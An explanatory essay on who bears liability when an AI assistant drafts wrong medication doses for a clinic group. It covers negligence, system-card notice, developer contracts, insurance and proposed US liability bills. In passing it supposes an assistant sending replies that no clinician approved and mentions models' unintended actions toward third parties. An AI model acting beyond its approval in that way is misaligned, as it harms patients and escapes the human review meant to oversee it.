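*AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's buy-back offer in June 2026 because the price was too good. A business in that position may argue that its chatbot had no authority to make promises, but Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that the customer may still have a claim for misrepresentation, depending partly on where the business put the chatbot and what it invited people to ask. The clinics' patients have more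 reason than Moffatt had to rely on the replies they get, because they read them inside a private account, supposedly after a clinician has approved them.

None of these disputes involved an agent that acted on its own. A California statute, AB 316, would cover such a case. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else shared the blame. If the clinics' assistant sent an unapproved reply, the clinics' best remaining argument might be that they could not have foreseen it. That would be hard to argue if the developer had told them that the model sometimes sends unauthorised messages.

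### What a disclosure changes

Negligence depends on what a defendant could foresee and on what it would have cost to prevent the harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand put the second point as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

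Suppose the clinics' developer discloses that 6% of drafts are wrong when a record contains two medication lists, and 0.7% otherwise. Suppose also that reviewers would catch 95% of errors instead of 70% if they spent two more minutes on a draft. Based on the earlier figures, each faulty reply that goes out costs the clinics €220 on average, including the rare large claims.

| Each month | Extra check on all 10,000 drafts | Extra check on the 1,000 drafts with two lists |
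|---|---|---|
| Cost of the reviewers' time | €20,000 | €2,000 |
| Faulty replies prevented | 30 | 15 |
| Losses avoided | €6,600 | €3,300 |

Without the disclosure, the clinics could only check everything more slowly, and they could defend a decision not to do so. Once they know about the two lists, they can prevent half as many faulty replies as that slower checking would, for a tenth of the cost, and it is hard to see a good reason for refusing. Courts seldom make this calculation so literally, and they would also count injuries to patients who never bring a claim.

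Disclosure matters less for the general risk that a language model might be wrong, because no business that relies on one today can plausibly claim not to know this, and developers warn of it in their standard contracts. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, write that product liability depends on the words "foreseeable" and "knew", and they expect companies that use AI to face claims as well as those that make it. For the clinics, the argument will usually be about whether they knew of the particular weakness that hurt the patient.

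A false disclosure helps the deployer instead. If the developer had told the clinics that drafts with two lists were no riskier than the rest, the clinics would have had a reason to treat all drafts alike. They could also use that statement in a claim against the developer.

### Does an unread system card count as notice?

Suppose the developer reported the problem on page 212 of a 300-page system card, and nobody at the clinics opened it. The law often treats people as knowing what a reasonable person in their position would have found out. No court appears to have decided whether this makes a deployer responsible for knowing the contents of a system card it hasn't read.

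The card's length alone seems a poor excuse for a business that uses a model with patients. Someone at the clinics could have searched the file for "medication" in a minute without reading most of it. The clinics would have a better excuse if the developer had published the card after they signed, or had added the finding later without telling customers. A poor score on a general medical benchmark would be even weaker notice, because it wouldn't point to the two lists.

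The contract may settle part of the question. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, require API customers to follow its documentation when using the API. If the warning were in that documentation, the clinics could hardly argue they had no duty to read it.

A court might decide that careful clinics would have found the warning on page 212, and also that a careful developer would have put it somewhere more prominent. The two companies would then share responsibility for the patient's injury.

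### One wrong dose, four sets of facts

Suppose there were two medication lists in the record of the patient who spent three days in hospital after a clinician approved the wrong dose. The table is based on the assumption that she has to prove negligence or a defect under ordinary American or English principles.

| What happened before | Claim against the clinics, and their defence | Claim against the developer, and its defence | Unsettled |
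|---|---|---|---|
| Developer disclosed the 6% rate; clinics flagged such records and added a second reviewer | Careless review. Defence: the safeguards and the review were reasonable | Unsafe design. Defence: no practical safer design existed | How much human review is enough |
| Developer disclosed the rate; clinics ignored it | Deploying without safeguards. Defence: the safeguards would not have caught this error | Unsafe design. Defence: the clinics' inaction caused the injury | When a customer's inaction relieves the developer |
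| Developer knew the rate and withheld it | Inadequate testing. Defence: they could not reasonably have found the pattern | Failure to warn. Defence: the clinics would not have acted on a warning | How far a deployer may rely on a developer's silence |
| No one tested | Deploying an untested system. Defence: they followed common practice | Inadequate testing. Defence: it cannot test every customer's use | How much testing each company owed |

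The clinics' position is strongest in the first case, but they could still lose. An employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness, so if one reviewer approved the draft without reading it, the clinics could be liable no matter how good their procedures were. In the EU, the patient might also have a claim under the new Product Liability Directive without having to prove that anybody was careless.

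The clinics' position is weakest in the second case. The developer would argue that the clinics' inaction, rather than the model, was the real cause of the injury. American courts call this a superseding cause and are less likely to accept it when the inaction was foreseeable. A developer that knows its customers are busy can probably foresee that some will ignore a warning. A court could well blame both companies and give the clinics the larger share.

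If the developer withheld the rate, the clinics would seem much less at fault, but they would still have to explain their own testing. A random test of 300 drafts would include about 30 with two lists. At a 6% error rate, the chance of at least one error among those 30 is 1 − 0.94³⁰, or 84%. The patient's lawyers could say that an ordinary test would probably have revealed a problem. The clinics could reply that one or two wrong doses would not have revealed the pattern. That reply is fair, because the expected number of errors in the test is only 1.8, while the developer had seen nine.

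When no one has tested, both companies may argue that others in their industry do no better. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that this defense is not enough if the precaution was cheap and plainly useful. The patient would also have to show that a test would have made a difference. The same 84% helps to show this, provided the clinics would have acted on one or two errors. The hardest question is how to divide the testing, because the developer has never seen the clinics' records and the deployer cannot see inside the model.

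### What the contracts require

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 leave most of this risk with customers that accept the standard terms.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No warranty that outputs are accurate | No guarantee of accuracy, but a warranty that the service matches its documentation |
| Customer's duties | Judge whether outputs suit the use and where people should review them; warn users to check facts | Sole responsibility for judging accuracy and suitability |
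| Limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Developer covers outside claims about | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Customer covers outside claims about | Its data and its users' inputs; forbidden uses | Its applications and content; use in breach of the agreement |

The last two rows concern indemnities, which are promises to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Neither developer promises to pay if a hallucination injures someone.

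The word "applications" in OpenAI's column is the clinics' biggest worry, because their assistant is an application built on the model. If the patient sued OpenAI over the wrong dose, OpenAI could ask the clinics to pay its legal costs and any damages. OpenAI's liability limit has an exception for indemnities, so it would cap most of what OpenAI might owe the clinics but not what they owed OpenAI under the indemnity. Courts in some places refuse to make one company pay for another's own negligence unless the contract clearly says so, so the clinics' protection might depend on where the case is heard. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower because it doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the contract.

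OpenAI's agreement has since changed little. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes a version dated 1 January 2026 that still excludes indirect damages. The separate service terms add that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, so a court may question how much weight to give that statement, but the clinics should assume that OpenAI would rely on it.

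### Why the patient isn't bound, and what the clinics can recover

The clinics and the developer can decide between themselves who ends up paying, but the patient never agreed to their contracts, so they can't give away her right to sue either of them. Anthropic requires its customers to tell users that outputs may be false, and the clinics could put such a notice on the portal. The notice might affect what a reasonable patient would believe, but it would not waive her claim, and courts are reluctant to enforce medical waivers anyway. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient gave up the right to sue for negligence.

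The limits could greatly reduce what the clinics recover from the developer. Suppose the patient recovers €20,000 from the clinics, and a court finds the developer 60% responsible. The clinics could ordinarily seek a contribution of €12,000. If they paid the developer €300 a month, a 12-month limit would reduce that to €3,600, assuming the limit covers contribution claims. Anthropic's wording probably covers them, since it applies to negligence, strict product liability and foreseeable losses. The clinics might also recover none of the €25,000 they spent rechecking old replies, because the developer would call it an indirect loss.

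The clinics have the best chance of escaping the limit if the developer knew about the dose errors and kept quiet. They could argue that its silence was gross negligence, to which OpenAI's limit doesn't apply. Anthropic's contract has no such exception, but its limit applies only as far as the law permits. For most customers outside Europe that means California law, under which a company can't contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that this also rules out caps on damages for wilful injury. It is unsettled whether silence about a known error rate counts as wilful injury, and the clinics would need the developer's internal records to argue that it does. Anthropic's European customers would argue under Irish law instead.

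A customer with some bargaining power could ask that the liability limit not apply to serious failures the developer had measured but not disclosed. A developer might accept this more readily than a promise of accuracy, because it could avoid the liability entirely by emailing the customer about those failures.

### What insurers cover

Many businesses have insurance that neither mentions AI nor excludes it, which the trade calls "silent" cover. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) lists cyber, technology errors-and-omissions, property and general liability policies among those that may cover AI losses. But a $5 million policy might allow only $25,000 for AI, according to a broker quoted in Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times article.

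Armilla, a start-up, sells a specialised alternative policy underwritten at Lloyd's of London. The announcement, Armilla (2025), lists hallucinations among the failures the policy addresses. But according to the Financial Times article, it pays out only if the AI performs worse than the insurer initially expected, for example by giving correct information 85% of the time after starting at 95%. Chaucer, the lead underwriter, describes the product as available to US policyholders, so a European clinic group might not have been able to buy it.

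This trigger fits the clinics' problem badly. If their assistant's error rate had stayed at 1.2% of drafts, the wrong dose would be part of its expected performance. Even if the error rate tripled to 3.6%, accuracy would fall only from 98.8% to 96.4%. Before buying the policy, the clinics would need to know how large a fall in accuracy triggers it and who measures the fall.

Before offering cover, Armilla assesses a model and how likely it is to get worse, and Chaucer has said that it will refuse systems it considers too likely to break down. A developer's test record would therefore help a business buying insurance. But under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business must tell its insurer about material facts that it knows or ought to know, including what a reasonable search would have revealed. If the clinics left the 6% rate out of their application because nobody had read the system card,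 the insurer might reduce the payout or, in some cases, refuse to pay.

Other insurers are reducing their cover for AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies in January 2026, according to Fenwick. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional versions. Two remove cover for bodily injury, which would include the patient's, and the third excludes only "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Nobody yet knows how many insurers have adopted them. Berkley, another insurer, has a broader exclusion, which it calls absolute, for directors', errors-and-omissions and fiduciary policies. It also applies when a customer fails to spot AI content that came from someone else.

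The clinics would normally claim on their malpractice policy first when a patient is injured. The three standard exclusions don't apply to that kind of policy, but the clinics should still ask their insurer in writing whether the policy covers replies drafted by software.

### The professional's duty to check

A clinician who approves a draft adopts it as medical advice, and having software write it is no more of a defence than having a trainee write it. OpenAI's contract for ChatGPT for Healthcare similarly requires users to always verify the output and use independent professional judgment.

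In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers said he had not realised that it could do so. The judge sanctioned him anyway, but also faulted the lawyers for standing by the citations after the court questioned them. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that the amount of checking a lawyer owes depends on the tool and the task. By that standard, a known error rate ought to affect how closely a lawyer checks the tool's output.

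The same reasoning applies to a doctor, within limits. A doctor who knows that a record with two medication lists is dangerous can be expected to look at both, but one who has 30 seconds for each draft and has never seen the developer's warning can't reasonably be expected to guess which drafts need more time. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a case about invented citations, the English High Court told the leaders of the legal profession that guidance on AI was not enough and that they had to take practical measures to make sure lawyers followed it. For the clinics, a practical measure would be to put a warning on the draft whenever the record contains two lists and to schedule enough time for someone to read both.

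## Should a developer that discloses more be liable for less?

A developer that measures and publishes its model's errors in drug doses helps its customers avoid them, but it also gives an injured patient's lawyers proof that it knew about them. Some proposals would therefore reward disclosure with protection from lawsuits, while others would hold developers liable however much they disclose.

### The RISE Act

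Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. VentureBeat (2025) calls it the first stand-alone bill to pair a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency mandate. The *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional has a licence and a duty of care, and exercises independent judgment when using tools.

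To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before release and maintain both afterwards. The card would describe the sources of training data, evaluation methods, performance metrics, intended uses, limitations and safeguards against errors, at least as rigorously as other developers' cards do. The specification would contain the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including its system prompt and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. The developer could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justified each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses.

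That is more than downstream providers get from the EU's form, which has no field for test results. But the bill doesn't require a particular metric or a sample size, and matching other developers' rigour means little if most of them don't report a sample size.

The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and customers could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity for any later harm that the missing update caused.

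The clinics' developer finished its test on 16 October, so it would have until 15 November to disclose the problem with two medication lists. If it stayed silent and a patient received a wrong dose in January, she could sue, provided she could show that an update would have prevented her injury. If she received the wrong dose on 10 November, when the developer had known about the problem for 25 days, the developer would probably still be immune unless a court considered its silence reckless.

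The Senate referred the RISE Act to its commerce committee, and the planned start date of 1 December 2025 passed without Congress enacting the bill. In September 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo said he had not yet seen "a serious AI bill" reach the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

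### How the immunity would apply to the clinics

If the clinics were in the United States, the immunity would cover a wrong dose in a draft a clinician had reviewed and approved. It would not cover a public chatbot's wrong answer to a patient about her medicine, because no professional would be using the product. It also would not cover a reply the assistant sent without approval.

If a clinician approves a draft after two seconds, the patient could argue that the clinician didn't exercise the independent professional judgment the bill's definition requires, and that the developer has therefore lost its protection. The developer's immunity might then depend on how carefully its customers' staff work, which it can't observe.

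The clinics might also count as developers, because the bill's definition includes anyone who modifies an AI product or controls its functions. To claim immunity, they would have to publish their own model card and system prompt. The bill doesn't settle whether that immunity would cover a claim that their employee had reviewed a draft carelessly. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) stresses that professionals keep their duty to verify the output, so the sponsor presumably did not intend the immunity to cover such a claim.

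### Two bills that would extend liability

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would let a person harmed by an AI system sue its developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, or, under strict liability, a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous.

To win a failure-to-warn claim, the patient would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would not have to warn of an "open and obvious" risk. That exception might cover the fact that language models make mistakes, but it would hardly cover a pattern of mistakes that only the developer had measured. Harm includes financial injury, so the patient who paid €300 for an unnecessary blood test could bring a claim, which she could not do under the EU directive.

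A company that bought a finished assistant would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the assistant or intentionally misused it. It could also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss it from the case once a solvent developer was a party. But the clinics designed their own assistant, so they would probably count as its developer and face strict liability. The bill would still help them with their contract, because a clause that unreasonably limited the model developer's liability would be unenforceable. A cap of 12 months' fees might be such a clause.

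The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has had no recorded votes, according to wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes similar liability terms in Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026.

The SAFE AI Act is newer and mainly concerns safety regulation. Three members of the House released an outline on 19 November 2026. One of them, Sara Jacobs, describes the proposal as a floor that states could exceed, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A later discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and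 Ford, 2026). Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

| What goes wrong | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician reviews and approves a wrong dose | Developer immune if it met the conditions | Patient can sue the developer | Depends on whether a faulty draft counts as an "action" |
| The assistant sends a reply that nobody approved | No immunity | Patient can sue the developer | Probably covered |
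| A patient gets a wrong dose from a public chatbot | No immunity | Patient can sue the developer | Doubtful, since a user may not be a third party |

The SAFE AI Act's liability terms therefore seem to fit failures of controllability better than hallucinations.

### What immunity could buy, and who would pay for it

Lummis argues that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. Immunity would remove much of that risk in exchange for information, which can be valuable. On the earlier figures, the clinics could avoid €3,300 in losses a month by spending €2,000 on extra checks of drafts with two medication lists. If they learned about the pattern only because of the RISE Act, the Act would save them €1,300 a month, or €15,600 a year.

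In return, the clinics would lose their claim for a contribution when a patient sued them, because a company that isn't liable to the patient usually owes no contribution. In the earlier example, the developer's share of a €20,000 claim was €12,000, but the contract capped it at €3,600. The clinics would be better off unless they faced more than four such claims a year. Without the cap, they would be worse off after two.

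The patient could do much worse if the clinician reviewed the draft with reasonable care but missed an error that most reviewers would also have missed. The clinics would not be negligent and the developer would be immune, so the patient would bear the whole loss, although she could neither test the model nor check the draft against her record. This is a serious flaw in a bill that relies on professionals to protect their clients.

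Supporters of liability want to put the cost on the company that can change the model. Durbin argues that letting victims sue will force companies to design for safety (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues in its summary of a model bill that strict liability would give developers a powerful reason to make models safe before release. The bill would also void contracts that require others to indemnify the developer.

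### The incentive not to know

Liability encourages testing only if a developer expects to pay for harm from dangers it never looked for. Suppose a test costs €100,000 and has a one-in-four chance of revealing a fault. The fault would cost €1 million to fix and would cause €4 million in injuries if left unfixed. A developer that tests and fixes what it finds can expect to spend €100,000 plus a quarter of €1 million, or €350,000.

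| Liability rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test and any fix |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays only for faults it knew about | €0 | €350,000 |
| Developer pays for all injuries | €1 million | €350,000 |
| Developer pays for all injuries, but only one victim in five recovers | €200,000 | €350,000 |

A developer that cares only about money would test under the second rule but not under the first. The third row is probably closest to real life, since many patients never learn that software caused their injury. Strict liability would make the test worthwhile only if victims recovered at least 35% of their losses.

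Negligence also covers what the developer should have known, but a patient then has to show that a reasonable developer would have run the test. The developer's files will contain nothing to help her. A developer might also run the test without writing down the result, which would make its knowledge harder to prove but would also make the fault harder for its engineers to fix.

Under the RISE Act, a developer that found the fault could disclose it instead of fixing it, so learning about it would cost little more than the €100,000 test. But the 30-day disclosure period starts only when the developer "discovers" a failure mode, so a developer that never tested would have nothing to disclose and would normally remain immune. The requirement to match other developers' rigour would encourage testing, and a court might treat a deliberate refusal to test as reckless. Neither would have much effect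 if the whole industry neglected the same test.

### An economic model of effort and checking

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, examines whether the developer or the operator, meaning the professional who uses the system, should pay when a hallucination harms someone else.

In the model, the operator can either do nothing, which is safe but brings no benefit, or take a risky action. At the clinics, this might be approving a change of dose. The risky action brings a benefit V, but with probability q the circumstances are bad, and the action also causes harm H to a third party and damages the operator's reputation by d.

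The AI system recommends whether to act. With probability p the system is reliable and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The chance of a correct recommendation is therefore

p + (1 − p) ÷ 2 = (1 + p) ÷ 2

The developer can spend money to raise p above a publicly known starting level, but the operator can't see whether it has done so. The operator can pay k to check the recommendation. A check exposes a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm.

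If the operator is liable, it checks and acts exactly as much as it should for society as a whole. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because customers won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable, it does invest in accuracy, but the operator has less reason to check. (An operator with a lot of reputation to lose may instead check too much, or avoid useful risks.)

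Better checking can also make the developer invest less. If nobody checks, raising p from 0 to 1 would save a liable developer qH ÷ 2 in expected damages. If the operator checks, the same increase would save only (1 − m)qH ÷ 2, because the checks already prevent some of the harm.

For one chart, De Chiara and colleagues set V and d at 4, H at 20, q at 30%, m at 80% and k at 0.2. The table shows the two companies' combined gain after they pay for the harm, calculated from those values and the chart's cost function.

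| Starting reliability | Operator liable, accuracy hidden | Developer liable, accuracy hidden | Operator liable, accuracy public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 2.04 | 2.19 | 2.22 |

When accuracy is hidden and starting reliability is 50%, operator liability does better than developer liability because the operator checks for hallucinations, which does more good than the developer's improvement from 50% to 63%. At a starting reliability of 80%, there are fewer hallucinations for the checks to catch, and developer liability does better. The two are about equal at 65%.

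The last column contains the best theoretical argument for giving developers immunity in return for disclosure. When customers can see how accurate a system is, they pay more for a better one, so the developer invests in accuracy even without the threat of a lawsuit. The operator remains liable and checks when it should. De Chiara and colleagues prove that this arrangement is efficient within their model.

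The result holds only if customers can see the system's true accuracy, which few system cards would let them do. The model also assumes that both parties can pay for all the harm, that they know how well checking works, and that there is only one developer. It contains no data about real companies.

The results depend heavily on m. If checks caught only a third of hallucinations, operator liability with hidden accuracy would be worth 0.75 at a starting reliability of 50%, and developer liability would do better there too. Physicians caught about a third of faulty drafts in Biro and colleagues' simulation.

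De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the operator pays unless it checked the recommendation, in which case the developer pays. This is nearly the reverse of the RISE Act, which frees the developer from liability when a professional uses the product with independent judgment. Simple operator liability would do better than this rule in only a few situations, but the rule leads operators to check too much, sometimes only to shift liability to the developer. Courts would also have to establish whether the operator really checked. At the clinics, a log might show that a clinician had opened a draft, but not that the clinician had read it.

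### Disclosure as a condition or as evidence

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) proposes that developers should escape liability only if they sufficiently disclose their "inputs", mainly data and training. This is different from requiring them to publish test results. The clinics would not learn about the dose errors from a list of training sources.

Kretschmer and colleagues would divide liability according to how a system is deployed and where the problem came from. If the developer keeps updating the system, as with a chatbot, it would be liable for problems that nobody caused deliberately, such as a language with too little training data. The developer and deployer would be jointly liable for problems that someone exploits or creates, such as an attack. Both companies would therefore share liability for a forged letter at the clinics. Kretschmer and colleagues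 would also stop developers from using contracts to pass on their duty to correct unlawful outcomes. They argue that the company closest to the user may be unable to fix the model.

Another view is that careful developers need no special protection, because thorough documentation already reduces their liability by helping them prove that they took care. Its supporters point to safety records in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The argument is persuasive for a developer that finds a fault and fixes it, but much less so for one that finds a fault it can't afford to fix. That developer has the strongest reason not to disclose the fault, and its customers have the greatest need to know about it.

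### Designs between immunity and full liability

A rebuttable presumption of care would be a smaller reward than immunity. If a developer had published a complete test record, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the patient proved otherwise. She could use the record itself as evidence, for example if it showed the 6% error rate and the developer had left out the setting that would have reduced it. The presumption would have no effect on strict liability, where care is irrelevant, and it might cause a patient who couldn't afford an expert to lose a good negligence case. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, has raised safe harbours for trustworthy AI practice as an open question.

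Lawmakers could instead shield developers from liability only for risks they had disclosed. The clinics' developer would be protected for errors caused by two medication lists, but not for another pattern of errors that it knew about but had not disclosed. This would give developers a reason to report what they find, but also to list every imaginable failure. The protection should therefore apply only when the disclosure includes a measured failure rate, the test conditions and advice that the deployer can act on.

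A developer can disclose a risk precisely and still be better placed than its customers to reduce it. Suppose a developer could reduce a model's errors for every customer by switching on a setting, but leaves it off. Clinics that use the model would then have to pay for extra checks. Disclosing a risk should therefore not protect a developer from liability for dangers it could reasonably have removed.

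Neither design forces a developer to look for faults, but mandatory testing would. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress create duties to test models for emergent capabilities and to monitor, report and respond to harm after release. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would test models before deployment. The main difficulty is choosing the tests, since a regulator concerned with cyberattacks might never require tests involving medication lists.

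The AI LEAD Act suggests a way to combine mandatory tests with liability. A product that broke an applicable safety rule would automatically count as defective for the risks the rule addressed, while compliance would be evidence in the developer's favour but not a complete defence. If a regulator required a test with conflicting medication lists for any model sold for medical use, skipping the test would be worse for the developer than finding a fault. A developer that ran the test and told the clinics about the 6% error rate could also be presumed to have warned them adequately. The patient could still sue over the setting the developer left out.
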